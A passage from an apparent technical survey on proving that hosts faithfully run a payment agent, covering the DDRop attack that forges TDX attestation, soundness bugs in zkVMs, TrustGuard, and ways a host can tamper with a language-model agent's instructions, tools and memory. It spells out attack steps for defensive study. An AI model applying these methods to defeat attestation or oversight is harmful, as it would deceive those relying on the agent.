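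Without a tree, the processor relies on access rules to keep the host's software from restoring old data, and these rules have failed too. CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack, discarded recent changes from an AMD processor's cache, so a protected virtual machine read older values from memory. Lie and colleagues had used a model checker to find essentially this attack in a design for XOM twenty years earlier. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another case where a hypervisor can make the security processor read old data from memory while the latest version is still in a cache.

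### A lost write and a false measurement

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the missing freshness guarantee with a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The board can discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. If it discards the write that changes the agent's total from 20 to 90, the encrypted 20 stays in memory. The processor later reads and decrypts the 20, then continues with the old total.

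The board costs less than $200 to build, and the attacker needs only one brief visit to the machine to install it. The attack then runs from software, so the attacker must also control the host's operating system or hypervisor. Earlier attacks on DDR5 only observed memory traffic. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say theirs is the first to change how an up-to-date TDX system behaves.

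On TDX, one lost write led to a forged attestation report:

1. The host starts a virtual machine of its own, containing any program it likes. Intel's trusted firmware records the machine's true measurement.
2. The firmware also manages an encrypted table that translates this machine's addresses into places in physical memory. When the table needs another page, the firmware first fills that page with empty entries.
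3. The board discards this write. The page still holds old data that the attacker had prepared, and the data decrypts into working entries. These give the rogue machine access to memory it should never reach.
4. The rogue machine finds the firmware's record of its measurement and replaces it with the measurement of a program that the customer trusts.
5. When the rogue machine requests a report, the firmware signs the false record.

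The signature is genuine, and the attack doesn't require a bug in the firmware. Even a proof that the firmware always empties new pages and records the right measurement would not have stopped the rogue machine from getting its report, because the proof would have assumed that memory returns what the processor last wrote.

For the payment agent, this undermines the argument that the running program is the one that was verified. The bank calculates the measurement of the verified agent and finds the same value in a properly signed report, but the machine is running an altered version with a limit of 100,000. The altered version still has a different signing key from any genuine agent the bank already knows, so the danger is greatest when the bank first registers an agent or accepts a replacement key.

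TDX has two modes for protecting memory integrity. The default, logical integrity, tracks which memory belongs to protected machines so that ordinary software can't tamper with it unnoticed. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds an authentication tag to each block.

| Result of DDRop | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another customer's memory | Yes | No |
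| Switching on debug mode in another customer's machine | Yes | No |
| Giving the attacker's own machine a false measurement | Yes | Yes |

In the default mode, the rogue machine can overwrite the settings of a customer's machine, but it has the wrong key, so what it writes decrypts to random noise. Each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of turning on debug mode, and at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. The host can then copy the customer's memory in readable form and restore the original settings. The customer's machine keeps running, and its attestation report doesn't change.

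Authentication tags stop the debug attack because data written with the wrong key fails the check. They don't stop the forged measurement, because the firmware stores a machine's measurement under that machine's own key. Cryptographic integrity would therefore protect the payment agent's signing key, but not the bank from an impostor.

DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks freshness too. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect there as more limited, and the researchers report forging the attestation measurement only on TDX.

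### Whether physical access should count

Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings on DDRop but said the attack is outside their threat models because it requires physical access. Both companies had set this limit before the findings. Intel had already cited a 2021 publication when explaining that its large-memory encryption provides no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities. AMD refers customers to a technical paper that lists what SEV-SNP covers. Readers can find the assumption in these documents, as they can find seL4's assumptions in its list.

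But the companies and their customers present confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which controls physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to grant access. A threat model that excludes physical access therefore omits the attacks that customers are least able to prevent.

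AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that the company considered out of scope but fixed anyway as an extra precaution. AMD declined to fix the attack in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, citing the threat model. One possible reason for the difference is that new firmware could deal with the first attack, whereas adding freshness would require different hardware and slow down every customer's workloads.

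The vendors' position is reasonable for some hosts. If the payment agent runs at a large cloud company, the most likely attacker is probably someone who has broken into the company's systems remotely, and up-to-date hardware still gives the agent useful protection against such an attacker. A provider that planted circuit boards in its own servers would also risk losing its business if anyone found out. But if the agent runs on a server in the office of a customer it is supposed to restrain, that customer can get physical access to the server without any effort.

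The bank can't tell from an attestation report which situation it is in. A dishonest provider also needs to alter only one server, because it can send the agent's connections there. The bank can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular chips it knows are in a well-guarded building, which is close to what TEE Anchor proposes. The bank would then rely on the building's guards and locks, which no proof covers.

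### A computer that erases its keys

Hardware can also be designed to respond when someone opens it. In the late 1990s, IBM began selling the 4758, a small computer on a card that plugs into a server. An enclosure of fine conducting lines surrounds its processor and memory, and sensors measure temperature, voltage and radiation. If someone cuts through the enclosure or a sensor reading is abnormal, a circuit erases the memory that holds the keys. A battery keeps this protection working even when the card is out of the server.

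The payment agent would fit well on such a device. The signing key, the daily total and the clock could stay inside the enclosure, so the host couldn't restore an old total or move the date forward. The host couldn't attach DDRop's board either, because the connection between processor and memory is inside too. The host could still cut the power or discard payment orders. Opening the device would destroy the key. The agent could then no longer pay anyone, but the bank would much prefer that to a stolen key.

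This design doesn't easily extend to a server with a terabyte of memory. The 4758 had only a few megabytes, and a sealed enclosure is hard to cool. A dead battery or extreme cold during shipping can also trigger the tamper response and erase an honest owner's keys.

The 4758 was the first device to pass the highest level of the American government's standard for cryptographic hardware, which required a formal model of the device's security. IBM's researchers checked properties of their model with the proof assistant ACL2. But a theorem about when software may use a key can't show that a drill will break one of the conducting lines. For that, IBM relied on engineering and on laboratories that attacked the device.

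In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without disturbing its enclosure. They sent commands that IBM's banking software permitted, in an order its designers hadn't anticipated, and then used cheap equipment to search for the keys. The physical protection worked as intended, but the software's specification was wrong, and IBM had to change the software.

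### Can a proof cover a physical device?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want proofs to cover more of the hardware. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that people will be able to control very capable AI only by building systems that provably meet formal specifications, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically or physically impossible. AI could do the hard work of finding the proofs, and people could check them with simple, trusted programs.

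Their proposal includes provably compliant hardware, a physical device with a proof that it meets its specification. Such a device could refuse to run any program that lacks the required proof, much as Necula and Lee's kernel did. It would also need to detect tampering and erase its keys, as the 4758 does. If this worked, the payment agent's owner would have a proof about the machine as well as the program.

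In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about symbols applies to the world only to the extent that the symbols describe it accurately. Engineers would need good models and precise measurements of the real system, but they have neither for many of the dangers that concern AI researchers, such as those involving biology. Anyone who relies on a proof about a physical device also has to inspect the device to confirm that it matches the design, and has to keep inspecting it in case someone changes it.

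DDRop supports this last objection. A server can match its design when it arrives, but an attacker with a small circuit board can, in a few minutes, make its memory behave differently from any model that Intel's engineers might have used. The bank cannot inspect the server, and the attacker forges the attestation report that should replace an inspection.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Tegmark, Omohundro, Nora Ammann and many others, partly answers Dickson. It calls for a guarantee relative to an explicit model of the world, and allows the guarantee to be a probability. Ammann took a similar position in a 2025 reply to critics of the approach. This concedes Dickson's point about certainty, but such a guarantee can still be worth having if the model includes a strong enough attacker.

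To verify memory freshness, engineers can model a memory that returns any old value the attacker chooses, as Lie and colleagues did for XOM, and prove that a processor with a version tree stops when it reads an old value. That theorem would cover DDRop, and its proof would need assumptions only about the inside of the chip, not about the memory or its wiring.

The chip itself is harder, because someone still has to assume that nobody can read its key or change the number at the top of the tree without setting off a sensor. The 4758 also partly meets Dickson's demand for continual inspection, because it inspects itself from the day it leaves the factory and erases its keys if it finds something wrong. But engineers can test its sensors only against attacks they can think of. Any estimate of how likely the device is to keep its keys safe would have to include the chance that someone invents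 a way past those sensors, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that chance.

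## Proving each run to an outsider: zero-knowledge virtual machines and TrustGuard

The bank wouldn't have to estimate how well a chip guards its keys if it could check the payment agent's work directly. It could rerun the agent, as the owner of a mobile agent could with Vigna's execution traces, but that takes as much computing as the original run and requires all of the agent's data. With verifiable computation, the host instead attaches to each output a short mathematical proof that the output came from running a particular program on some input. The host can use any computer, even a faulty or simulated one, because the bank checks only the proof.

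Formal verification is done once, before the agent runs, and can't show that the host runs P. A proof of execution comes with each output and shows that the host ran P, but not that P is correct.

The theory goes back to the 1980s, but for a long time someone had to translate each program by hand into a network of additions and multiplications. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe that work as laborious and error-prone in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*. The designers of a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, do the translation once for a whole set of processor instructions, usually RISC-V, so developers can write ordinary programs.

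### From a run to a short proof

The bank first needs a way to identify the program. The developer compiles the payment agent and computes a commitment to it, essentially a hash, which the company RISC Zero calls an image ID. Changing the limit from 100 to 100,000 changes the commitment, just as it would change an enclave's measurement. The proof itself has to show that the instructions came from the program with that commitment, because there is no chip to attest to it.

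The host then runs the agent and records every step in a table called the execution trace. Each row describes one instruction and the values in the registers and memory. Even a short run can fill a million rows.

The zkVM's designers have turned the processor's rules into polynomial equations, called constraints, that a correct trace must satisfy. The equations use whole numbers modulo a large prime, which don't behave like a processor's numbers. For example, a byte can't exceed 255, so a processor that adds 200 and 100 in one byte gets 44 and carries 1. To reproduce this, the designers might write:

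> *a* + *b* = *c* + 256*k*, where *k* is 0 or 1 and *c* is between 0 and 255.

With 200 and 100, the only solution is *c* = 44 and *k* = 1. If the designers forgot to limit *c*, the host could also claim *c* = 300 and *k* = 0. According to Wen and colleagues, a production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of equations, so such mistakes are easy to make.

Checking every row would take the bank as long as rerunning the program, so the next step replaces the rows with polynomials. Suppose the payment agent signs three orders in a day, for 20, 40 and 30 units, and the trace contains only these numbers:

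| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far, T(*x*) | 0 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Next order, A(*x*) | 20 | 40 | 30 | – |

The host finds a polynomial T that passes through the totals and a polynomial A that passes through the orders. Each new total should equal the old total plus the order, so this expression must be zero when *x* is 0, 1 or 2:

> D(*x*) = T(*x* + 1) − T(*x*) − A(*x*)

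Suppose a dishonest host changes the last total from 90 to 50 to gain 40 units of allowance. D(*x*) then becomes −20*x*(*x* − 1), which is still zero at 0 and 1 but is −40 at 2.

A polynomial that is zero at 0, 1 and 2 must be a multiple of *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). The host therefore has to supply another polynomial, Q, that makes the two sides of this equation equal everywhere:

> D(*x*) = *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) × Q(*x*)

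The bank tests the equation at a single random point. For the false table, no Q satisfies the equation at every point, but a host that knew the point in advance could find a Q that satisfied it there. If the point were 10, the left side would be −1,800, and setting Q to −2.5 would make the right side match. At 11, the same Q fails because the left side is −2,200 and the right side is −2,475.

So the host has to commit to its polynomials before it learns the point. It can do this by putting their values in a tree of hashes and publishing the top hash. Later it reveals only the values the bank needs, along with the hashes that connect them to the top hash. A further test, such as FRI, checks that the values come from polynomials of limited degree. Without this test, the host could make up values that fit the equation at almost every point.

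In most systems the host, not the bank, computes the point by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so anyone can check the finished proof without contacting the host. For a long run, the host makes a separate proof for each part, then proves that it has checked them all, a technique called recursion. Wen and colleagues say that a verifier can check the result in milliseconds even if the run took hours. The "zero-knowledge" in the name means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so the bank doesn't need to see the trace.

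### The chance that a false proof passes

Suppose a trace has about a million rows, and the bank compares two polynomials, F and G, of degree at most 2²⁰. If they differ, F − G is a polynomial of degree at most 2²⁰ that isn't zero everywhere. Such a polynomial is zero at no more than 2²⁰ points, so F and G agree at no more than 2²⁰ points. If the bank picks the point at random from a field of 2⁶⁴ numbers, the chance of picking one where they agree is at most:

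> 2²⁰ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁴⁴, or about 1 in 18 trillion

This would be safe enough if the host had only one try, but a host that computes the point itself can try in private as often as it likes. It changes some irrelevant value, hashes again, and checks whether the new point suits its false trace. At a billion attempts per second, 2⁴⁴ attempts take a little under five hours. Designers therefore use larger fields. A field of 2¹²⁸ numbers lowers the bound to 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

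Other parts of a proof system can also fail by chance, and their error bounds may be less certain. Much of the recent work on zkVMs has been for Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers currently check each block by rerunning its transactions. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that many systems rely on unproven conjectures to reach their advertised security, and that researchers had recently disproved some of these conjectures. A system advertised as having 100 bits of security, meaning that a forgery should take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, might have only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier.

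The Foundation asked developers to reach 100 bits without such conjectures by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits by the end of the year. The December goals in *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) also include a security proof for each system's whole architecture.

### Joining the two kinds of proof

The argument for the payment agent now has two premises:

> Every run of P satisfies S whenever the assumptions A hold. This output came from a run of P.

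If both are true and A holds, the output satisfies S. This argument has the same form as the one for remote attestation, but its second premise doesn't depend on a chip's secret key, and A is much shorter. If the host's processor adds wrongly, or something else writes to the agent's memory, the trace breaks a constraint and the host can't produce a valid proof. Plundervolt, StackWarp and DDRop could stop the host from making a proof, but they wouldn't help it make a false one.

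The two premises must refer to the same program and the same definition of what each instruction does. A team from StarkWare and Carnegie Mellon University has connected them unusually closely. StarkWare's S-two system proves runs of programs on the company's virtual machine, Cairo. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to show that a table satisfying S-two's constraints guarantees a correct Cairo run. Members of the team had already used the same Lean definition of the machine to verify some compiled Cairo library functions, including one that checks digital signatures.

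That definition therefore only connects the two proofs. Someone relying on a verified function doesn't have to check whether the definition matches StarkWare's description of Cairo, because the combined theorem goes directly from the constraints to what the function does.

### What a proof of execution leaves open

A proof of execution shows that some input led to the output, but the host usually chooses the input. The host can therefore give the payment agent the same old total repeatedly and get a valid proof each time.

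The host can also see everything the agent does, because the trace contains every register and memory value. If the agent holds a signing key, the host can read it there. Zero knowledge protects secrets from the bank but not from the host, because the host makes the proof. Homomorphic encryption could hide the agent's data from the host, but it would add its own extra computation to that needed to prove each run.

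The payment agent therefore needs a different design, in which the bank accepts a proof instead of the agent's signature. The bank stores a hash of the agent's latest state, including the day's total. To get an order paid, the host must prove that P started from a state with this hash, received a request signed by the owner, and produced the order and a new state. The bank checks the date and the proof, pays, and replaces the old hash with the new one. If the host restores an old state, the hash doesn't match. If it runs the agent twice from the same state, the bank accepts only the first order it receives. Blockchain systems called rollups use zkVMs in much this way.

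This design prevents forged and repeated orders, and the agent has no key to steal. But the host can still withhold or delay an order, as *VET Your Agent* acknowledges of its own system. The host can also choose which waiting request to process first. If the agent makes random choices, the host may be able to rerun it until it produces a result the host likes.

A host can even use false inputs to take over the program, as in an Iago attack. In October 2025, RISC Zero disclosed that when a program requested input, the host's reply could write to any location in the program's memory. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61588* (2025) warns that the host could use this to run its own code inside the program. NIST's *CVE-2025-61588 Detail* lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The proofs were still correct, so RISC Zero's proof system and constraints needed no change. They showed that the committed program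 had run on the host's input, even when that input gave the host control of the program. As with Checkoway and Shacham's four-line program, the mistake was in library code, which RISC Zero supplied to developers.

### Missing constraints in RISC Zero and SP1

Flaws in the constraints are more dangerous still, because they can make a perfectly good program appear to have produced an output it never produced. Veridise's *RISC Zero's ZK-VM security* gives a simple example from an audit. To prove a division, the host supplies a quotient and a remainder, and the constraints check this equation:

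> numerator = quotient × denominator + remainder

For 6 divided by 2, the right answer is 3 with remainder 0, but 1 with remainder 4 also satisfies the equation. The designers had forgotten to require that the remainder be smaller than the denominator. RISC Zero fixed this flaw, and Veridise began using an automated tool to prove that the constraints allow only one result for each input. In March 2025, Veridise said it had confirmed this for one component and for a significant part of the RISC-V constraints in RISC Zero's upcoming version 2.0.

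In June, RISC Zero disclosed another missing constraint, this time in released versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. GitHub's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the flaw affected every instruction that uses three registers, two for the inputs and one for the result. A dishonest host could make the machine treat the first input as equal to the second. In an example from HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker*, the host could falsely prove that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, because the machine would divide 5 by 5 instead.

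The flaw could have removed the payment agent's limit. Suppose the agent checks an order for 5,000 units with a three-register instruction that tests whether 100 is less than the new total of 5,000. If the machine uses 5,000 in place of 100, the test is false because 5,000 is not less than itself, and the agent approves the order. A proof that the agent never exceeds 100 would still be correct, and the bank's copy of the verifier would accept the host's proof of the run.

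Christoph Hochrainer reported the flaw through RISC Zero's bounty programme. The company rated it critical, although GitHub's database lists its severity as low. RISC Zero disabled the affected verifiers on blockchains and fixed the constraints in version 2.1.0. It isn't clear from the advisory whether Veridise had already checked the faulty part.

The zkVM SP1 had similar trouble in early 2025. In *SP1 Security Update*, Guibas describes three soundness flaws on behalf of Succinct, SP1's maker. One was in Plonky3, a library that SP1 used, and involved values that the host reveals during a proof. To save time, the verifier combines several of them with a random weight. If the values are 5 and 3 and the weight is 4, it checks 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. A host that knows the weight in advance can claim 9 and 2, since 9 + 4 × 2 is also 17. The host has to compute the weight by hashing its earlier messages,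 but Plonky3 left the revealed values out of the hash, so the host could learn the weight first and then choose false values to suit it.

Another flaw let a host present a partial run as complete. SP1 programs check their declared outputs just before they stop, so a run that ended early could declare anything. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* reports that its researchers and their partners combined two bugs to generate false proofs. Guibas accepts only one of these as a vulnerability in SP1. The other requires a program that stops itself in an unusual way, and he considers it the developer's job to avoid that.

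Succinct fixed all three flaws, but new ones keep appearing. GitHub's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) describes a flaw, published in April, that let a host turn a proof that SP1's ordinary verifier would reject into one that would be accepted. Wen and colleagues found 14 more bugs in six widely used zkVMs, all since fixed. Their tool, BEAK, runs a program, alters the trace at a step where a mistake seems likely, and checks whether the constraints still accept it. In a test, it found 25 of 37 known bugs, so it probably misses some new ones too.

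If someone exploited such a flaw, the bank might never know, because a forged proof looks like any other valid proof and reveals nothing about the run that could expose the forgery.

### Verifying the proof systems

A bank that relies on a zkVM adds the zkVM's constraints and verifier to its trusted computing base, so these are good candidates for formal verification. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify the core of a new version, SP1 Hypercube, covering 62 RISC-V instructions. For each instruction, a theorem was supposed to show that any row satisfying the constraints matches what the official RISC-V model requires.

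Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reports that others examined the proofs and found them complete and correct for 51 of the 62 instructions. The table shows what was wrong with the remaining 11.

| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---|
| No theorem | 3 |
| Unfinished proof of the wrong specification | 4 |
| Unfinished proof of the right specification | 2 |
| Theorem with contradictory assumptions | 1 |
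| Theorem that leaves out some valid inputs | 1 |

The theorem with contradictory assumptions assumed, because of a copying mistake, that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. The constraints for that instruction turned out to be right. The wrong specifications described loading one byte from memory, but the instructions load two or four. Alex Hicks of the Ethereum Foundation found both kinds of mistake by having a language model review every theorem and its assumptions.

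The theorem that left out some inputs was about a jump instruction, and SP1 handled those inputs wrongly. An official RISC-V test exposed the bug, which made SP1 crash on some legitimate programs but couldn't produce a false proof. Succinct has fixed it.

Each of the 51 correct theorems covers only a single step. To conclude that a whole run is correct, a reader must also assume that memory returns what the program last wrote and that the system connects the separate tables properly. Neither assumption has been verified, and neither has the code that combines proofs, which contained the April 2026 flaw.

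Avigad and colleagues verify more of the path for S-two, because their theorem covers a complete run. They proved that the parts of the system exchange information correctly unless the random value is one of a small set of bad values. But they checked a Lean version of the code that generates the constraints, and they assume that the code that gathers everything together is correct. They also rely on a separate cryptographic argument that a valid certificate means the constraints hold.

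Other researchers are working on that last link. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes using AI systems to find proofs about basic parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero, with Lean checking every result. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a partly machine-checked proof for one protocol. It also cites several related projects, including ArkLib, a Lean library for verified proof systems, and leanerVM, some of whose proofs were still in unmerged proposals in November 2026.

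The Ethereum Foundation is spending $20 million on a project to verify the critical parts of zkVMs. Hicks (2026), who oversees the project, describes the software as a "large, complex, and unstable stack". Kadianakis says developers need to settle on a design before formal verification can reach its full potential. For now, the bank would be wise to require proofs from two independently built zkVMs before it accepts a large order, because a host would then need a flaw in both.

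### What proving costs

Checking a proof takes little computing, but making one takes far more computing than running the program. Ethereum provides the best recent figures for ordinary programs. According to Kadianakis, the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost fell by a factor of 45. By December 2025, zkVMs could prove 99 per cent of Ethereum's blocks in under ten seconds on the Foundation's target hardware. A block contains many transactions, whereas the payment agent only checks one signature, adds two numbers and compares the result with 100, so proving one of its orders should be affordable for most purposes.

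Neural networks take much more computation to prove, since even a modest language model does billions of multiplications for each word it produces. Proving them as ordinary processor instructions would be very slow, so researchers have designed special proof systems that use the fact that most of the work is multiplying matrices, which is easier to check than to do. To check that AB = C when each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, a verifier can choose a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and test whether A(B*r*) = C*r*. This takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong C has almost no chance of passing.

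In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, producing a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. A good graphics processor does the calculation itself in about a second. If proofs for neural networks sped up 60-fold, as proofs for Ethereum's blocks have, 15 minutes would become 15 seconds, still too slow for a conversation but fast enough for many payments.

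Often the bank doesn't need a proof for the neural network. If a network suggests payments and a small verified program enforces the daily limit, the host only has to prove that the small program ran. The host could still tamper with the suggestions, but it couldn't exceed the limit.

### TrustGuard: a small device that checks a large computer

TrustGuard, a design from Princeton University, also requires a computer to show that it produced its outputs correctly, but a small hardware device checks them instead of a distant bank. This device, the Sentry, sits between the computer and everything it communicates with. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) treats all hardware except the Sentry as untrusted, including the processor and memory. The Sentry releases an output only after confirming that the output came from running approved, signed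 software correctly.

The Sentry can't run programs by itself. The main processor runs the program and sends the Sentry the result of every instruction, and the Sentry repeats each calculation. It can be simpler and slower than the processor because it already has all the claimed results. Suppose a program multiplies 2 by 3, multiplies the result by 7, and adds 8. The processor has to do these steps in order. The Sentry receives the results 6, 42 and 50, and can check three things at once:

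> 2 × 3 = 6, 6 × 7 = 42, 42 + 8 = 50

If the processor had claimed 41 for the second result, the second check would fail.

The Sentry protects memory with a tree of counters and authentication codes, much like the one Intel dropped from SGX, and stores the top of the tree internally. If the memory returned an old total to the payment agent, the codes wouldn't match and the Sentry would block the order. It would also catch a multiplication error caused by low voltage. Outputs stay in a buffer until all the checks they depend on have finished.

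In simulations with a 2 GHz processor and a 1 GHz Sentry, TrustGuard reduced the number of instructions the processor completed per clock cycle by about 15 per cent and increased the system's energy use by 41 per cent. This overhead is tiny compared with that of a zkVM, but it has been shown only for a single-core processor, which must be modified to send its results to the Sentry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software using many cores could produce an answer along with evidence for it, so that the Sentry would need to check only a small program that examines the evidence.

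The payment agent's bank couldn't use TrustGuard as it stands. Zhang and colleagues assume that no attacker can physically reach the Sentry or the gap it guards, so TrustGuard protects a computer's owner from dishonest hardware makers but doesn't protect a bank from that owner. A host could unplug the Sentry, or read the agent's signing key from memory and use it on another machine. The bank would need a Sentry that signs approved orders with its own key, inside an enclosure like the IBM 4758's, and would have to trust the Sentry's maker. TrustGuard also doesn't guarantee availability or protection against timing leaks or mistakes in the signed software.

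The Sentry's simplicity should make it easier to verify. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with more than 15,000 for each of three high-performance processors. TrustGuard's designers wrote a proof on paper that the Sentry and the main computer work together correctly, and a version that the proof assistant Agda can check followed in 2025. This was a first step towards verifying the whole system. The bank would also want a proof that the Sentry's circuits follow the model, and some assurance that the factory built those circuits and nothing else.

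## Language-model agents on a host's server: Verifiable Execution Traces

The payment agent has so far been a short program that adds, compares and signs. Suppose its owner wants it to read incoming invoices, decide which are genuine, and pay those. Nobody knows how to write a short, provable program for that, so the owner adds a language model that reads the invoices and proposes payments. The verified program still enforces the daily limit.

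### What the agent consists of

*AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that run on edge devices, describes how a language-model agent usually works. Ordinary software, often called orchestration code, assembles a text and sends it to the model. If the model's reply names a tool to use, such as a supplier database, the orchestration code calls the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. Part of the text, the system prompt, contains the agent developer's instructions, including which tools the model may use and when. Model developers train their models to give these instructions priority over the rest of the text, which may come from strangers.

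The host can interfere with each part of the new payment agent:

| Part | Role | A change the host could make |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers learned in training | Turn text into proposed payments | Load a model trained to approve the host's invoices |
| Instructions | Explain which invoices to pay | Add the host's company to the approved suppliers |
| Orchestration code | Connects the parts and enforces the limit | Remove the limit |
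| Tools | Look up suppliers and send orders | Return "approved" for an unknown supplier |
| Memory | Records earlier invoices | Delete the record that an invoice has been paid |

Formal verification mainly helps with the orchestration code. Suppose the owner has proved that code correct, and an attestation report or a proof of execution shows that the host runs it. The host can still add a sentence to the instructions saying that invoices from Northgate Ltd are always valid. If the host owns Northgate, it can then collect up to 100 units a day without changing the code or making any theorem about it false.

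The bank therefore needs evidence about the other parts too. It can't expect a theorem that the model approves only genuine invoices, because nobody can yet state that property precisely or prove it for a model with billions of weights. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, assumes that language-model agents are not formally verifiable. At most, the bank can hope for proof that a particular model, with particular instructions and genuine tool results, proposed the payment.

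The model can't supply this evidence itself. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that a model computes the same function on an ordinary server as in an enclave, so any evidence about its surroundings has to reach it as text. The study gave models two kinds of evidence: a plain statement that they were running in an enclave, and a tool that returned an attestation report. A host that controls the text can fake both, which is consistent with the emulation argument.

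### Developers behind "autonomous" agents

Truth Terminal, an AI account that began posting on X in June 2024, became famous when the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Traders then created a cryptocurrency called GOAT in response to its posts. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that an AI wrote the posts but its creator, Andy Ayrey, approved them. The Blockworks writer also guesses, without offering evidence, that Ayrey nudged the account towards Andreessen. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* adds that Ayrey could change the agent's code or shut it down at any time.

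Ayrey doesn't seem to have hidden his role. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* introduces him as the "human operator" and says the rise in GOAT's price made the agent's holdings worth over a million dollars. With that much money involved, people had good reason to want to know which posts were the agent's, but they had no way to check.

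*VET Your Agent*, by Artem Grigor and colleagues at the University of Oxford, cites worse cases. It says developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise cryptocurrencies or authorise salary payments. Its evidence is posts on X, so these cases are best treated as allegations.

The evidence is stronger for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, its database listed 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, and a person could post as an agent by sending a simple web request. The site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI. Fortune (2026) reports that anyone on the internet could read and change the database, which held the agents' access keys.

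Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents acting alone from those a person was prompting. Many of the agents used software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li therefore measured how regularly each agent posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores more than 1. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.

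A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again, gave Li some independent support. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing. But an unreliable server could also make a genuine agent's posts irregular, and an owner who knew about the test could pass it by publishing their own writing on a four-hour timer.

### Traces and identity documents

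Grigor and colleagues propose Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a framework meant to provide evidence with each output that the declared agent produced it. They assume that the host may do anything except break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services that the agent uses. The party checking the evidence is honest but curious, and may try to learn the host's passwords or private instructions, so the evidence has to convince that party without revealing them.

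In VET, an agent consists of a model, called the core, and a set of tools. At each step, the core receives the transcript so far and produces some text *y* and possibly some tool calls. A tool call *t* with input *x* returns a result *r*. If *T* is the set of calls and results at one step, a run of the agent leaves this trace:

> τ = ((*y*₀, *T*₀), (*y*₁, *T*₁), …, (*y*ₙ, *T*ₙ))

For an invoice from Harlow Printing, the payment agent's trace might be:

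| Step | Text from the model | Tool and input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checking the supplier | Supplier list: Harlow Printing | Approved |
| 1 | Paying the invoice | Payment: 30 units to Harlow Printing | Order sent |

The trace is valid if the model really gave these replies, the tools really returned these results, and the transcript at step 1 is the starting transcript plus everything from step 0. An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as text from the model or as an input to a tool, such as the payment order. If the host changed "not found" to "approved" at step 0, the trace would be invalid even if the model's later replies were genuine.

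To check a trace, the bank needs to know which agent should have produced it. The Agent Identity Document, or AID, lists the model and each tool, along with the kind of proof each must provide and the keys for checking it. The agent's identity is a hash of the whole document. A host that swaps the listed model for another therefore creates a different agent, much as altering the code in an enclave changes its measurement. Earlier "agent cards" described what an agent could do but gave outsiders no way to check its outputs.

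The paper's sample AID, for a trading agent, has no entry for instructions or memory, but it contains the hash of a small program that turns the transcript into a request to the model. The payment agent's developer could put the instructions in that program, so that changing them would change the hash. The developer could also make the memory a tool with its own proof.

The host might still be able to write the first message. Grigor and colleagues note that people can steer language models towards arbitrary outputs, so they require a real run instead of a plausible trace constructed afterwards. But if the host can put "pay Northgate 30 units" in the first message, a real run may well produce that order. The bank should therefore also require the owner's signature on the first message.

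### The composition theorem

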